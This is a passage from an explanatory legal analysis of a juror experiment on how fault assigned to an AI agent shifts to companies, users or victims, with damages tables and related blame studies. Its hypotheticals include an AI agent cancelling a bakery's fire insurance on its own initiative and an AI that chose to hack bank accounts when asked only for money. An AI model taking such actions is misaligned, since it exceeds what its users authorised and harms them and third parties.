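Three participants first divided fault for the leaked manuscript identically: 10% to the author, 40% to Z Inc., 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. With the AI removed, one participant moved all of its 15% to Z Inc. Another assigned 12% to the author, 47% to Z Inc. and 41% to the editor, reasoning that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility." The third raised the author's share to 25% and the editor's to 45%, and lowered Z Inc.'s to 30%.

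On the absolute measure, any part of the AI's share that the company does not take over is leakage, so only the participant who moved all 15% to Z Inc. shows none. By this measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%). It went to the user alone in 31 verdicts, the victim alone in 23 and both in 17.

The proportional measure allows everyone's share to grow at the same rate until the total is 100% again. The verdict of 12%, 47% and 41% does exactly this, so it no longer counts as leakage, while the verdict that lowered Z Inc.'s share still does. The proportional figure is 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27%. (Two verdicts had given the AI all the fault, which left nothing to scale up.)

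Courts already use both calculations. When an employer is vicariously liable, its employee's share of the fault is added to its own. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), in which a Pennsylvania jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold for having to pay the whole award. American courts more often use proportional scaling when a defendant is bankrupt and the others have to cover its share.

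The absolute measure is more useful for attribution because the proportional measure uses the juror's initial view of the company as its baseline. Suppose a juror assigns 65% of the blame for the data loss to the AI, 20% to the store owner, 15% to the restaurant owner and none to Z Inc., the company that built and ran the AI. Scaling the other shares up to total 100% without the AI gives the store owner 57%, the restaurant owner 43% and Z Inc. still nothing. The proportional measure would show no leakage, even though Z Inc. receives none of the blame.

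Both figures may partly reflect people who would have changed their answers anyway. It is hard to know how many, because no comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list. Forgetting is unlikely to explain the changes, since the researchers reminded participants of their earlier answers.

### What the bakery recovers

Suppose a bookkeeper uses a software company's AI agent to manage a bakery's bills. The agent cancels the bakery's fire insurance to save money, and the bakery overlooks an e-mail confirming the cancellation. A fire then does $100,000 of damage. A juror first gives 10% of the fault to the bakery, 30% to the software company, 30% to the bookkeeper and 30% to the AI.

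The bakery's own percentage of fault reduces its award. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the bakery can collect its whole reduced award from either defendant at fault, just as the cyclist hit by the delivery robot could collect from the store. If both defendants can pay, the bakery gets the same total under either rule. The choice of rule matters when one defendant can't pay, and here the bookkeeper has no money.

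| Where the AI's 30% goes | Final fault (bakery / company / bookkeeper) | Recovered if both can pay | Bookkeeper broke, proportionate liability | Bookkeeper broke, joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | 10 / 60 / 30 | $90,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 |
| Bookkeeper | 10 / 30 / 60 | $90,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Bakery | 40 / 30 / 30 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

Under proportionate liability, moving the AI's share to the bookkeeper costs the bakery $30,000, as much as blaming the bakery itself. Even dividing the share proportionally, which counts as no leakage under one of the two measures, would leave the bakery with about $43,000 instead of $60,000.

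Moving the share to the victim can reduce the award far more in states that deny any award to victims who bear half the fault. If the juror had first assigned the bakery 20%, another 30% would raise its share to 50%, and it would receive nothing. A few states deny recovery to victims who bear any fault, so in those states the overlooked e-mail alone would bar the bakery's award.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. This would let an injured party collect full damages from the company when jurors shift blame to a user who can't pay. It is hard on a company that was only 30% at fault and has to cover $90,000, but the public may not object much. In an earlier paper, *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm*, Cha and Lima (2023) found that people held both users and developers legally responsible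 and expected developers to pay more.

The proposal does not address fault that jurors shift to the victim, as the last row of the table shows. It also fails when jurors find the company blameless, because joint and several liability applies only to defendants who bear some fault. Attributing the agent's conduct to the company would deal with both problems.

Jurors in a real trial set the percentages together. The others might talk a juror out of blaming the bakery, or they might all be persuaded to blame it. The experiment didn't include deliberation, so it can't show which is more likely.

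### Whether jurors adjust the facts to suit the money

If jurors know that one more percentage point would make a rich company pay for everything, they may be tempted to find it. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in the third round. Some participants learned only gradual rules, under which a small change in fault makes a small change in money. For the others, one rule had a cliff:

- A victim with any fault gets nothing.
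- A victim with at least 50% of the fault gets nothing.
- A defendant with any fault may have to pay the whole award.
- A defendant with at least 51% of the fault may have to pay the whole award.

Few participants changed sides. Between the second and third rounds, 10 of 258 verdicts crossed the threshold under the rules with cliffs, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned only gradual rules. None of the four rules had a statistically detectable effect on its own. Together, they raised the proportion of verdicts on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

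Nine of the ten changes that crossed the threshold helped the victim, and none of the participants who explained their changes mentioned it. One raised Z Inc.'s fault for the leaked manuscript from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming that the company had led the editor to believe the file would be safe, though the case included no such fact. Another lowered the store owner's share from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before.

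Nguyen and colleagues conclude that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault just to make joint and several liability apply. They estimate that the rule produced an increase of only 0.6 points, though the interval runs from a 6.4-point decrease to a 7.5-point increase. They tested it in the kidnapping and weight-loss cases, where most participants had assigned Z Inc. no fault and so could have raised its share. But they didn't tell participants whether the user could pay, and courts generally wouldn't tell jurors either. A juror who guessed that the influencer's fan couldn't pay might have been more tempted to assign Z Inc. some fault.

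### Earlier experiments on machines and companies

Leakage can occur only when the AI system can be assigned its own share of the fault, which was not possible in an earlier experiment by Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*. They asked judges in Minnesota, Ohio and Texas about a taxi that hit a jaywalking pedestrian who was glancing at her phone. Glare from a building had fooled either a human driver or the sensors of a self-driving car, and the same taxi company was the defendant in both versions. The judges put 52% of the fault on the company when the car drove itself and 43% when a person drove. They could divide fault only between the pedestrian and the company, so any fault they attributed to the software counted against the company.

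When a claim requires a bad motive, jurors may find a company less liable if an algorithm made the decision. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, asked men in the United States and Canada about a technology firm that had hired almost no women. On a 100-point scale, the men rated the firm's liability for intentional discrimination at 67 when a human recruiter had marked the women down, but at 49 when an algorithm had. They saw less prejudice in the algorithm and therefore less in the firm. Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination failed before reaching a jury, but a similar claim that went to trial might face this problem.

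Blame for the AI also depends on who chose the harmful method. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described to participants an AI that hacked bank accounts. When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47, on average. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the average ratings were 50 and 74. Because AI agents usually choose their own steps, future jurors may have a larger share of the fault to reassign from the AI.

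When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story, participants saw the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause. Participants rated each party on its own scale, so unlike jurors whose percentages must total 100, they could blame the developer without blaming anyone else less.

Companies don't seem inherently hard to blame. In an experiment in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), a farm manager used a fertilizer that polluted the groundwater. Participants blamed the manager about as much when it was a company as when it was a human. When the pollution made people ill, they blamed a robot manager less than either. Stuart and Kneer suspect that after serious harm, people blame the machine less because they look for a human who is really responsible. Nguyen's participants may have done the same, though the humans they blamed were often the user and the victim.

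### Telling jurors whose act it was

Nguyen's participants learned that the AI couldn't bear fault, but nobody told them whom to attribute its conduct to. Some decided for themselves; one wrote in the weight-loss case that if a machine can't be accountable, "its creator should bear the burden." Others divided the AI's share among the other parties, which was reasonable given what they had been told.

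Under an attribution rule, the court would instruct jurors to treat what the AI did as something Z Inc. did, and then decide how much fault Z Inc. bears. The experiment didn't include this instruction, so it is unclear how many jurors would follow it. A court could also ask jurors to give the AI a percentage and then add that figure to the company's, as the Pennsylvania court did with the employee's 19%. The court, rather than the jurors, would then reassign the AI's share, but the verdict form would have to list something no one can sue.

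Either method works only if the court knows which organization should receive the AI's share. Z Inc. was both developer and deployer in all four cases, so the participants never had to choose between two companies. Jurors in a case like *Mobley* might have to make that choice, and Colorado's new law expressly divides fault between developers and deployers.

The instruction would also be less useful for intentional wrongs, which the experiment left out. Like the men who judged the hiring algorithm, jurors could doubt that anyone had meant to deceive, even if they accepted that the false letters to investors were the company's.
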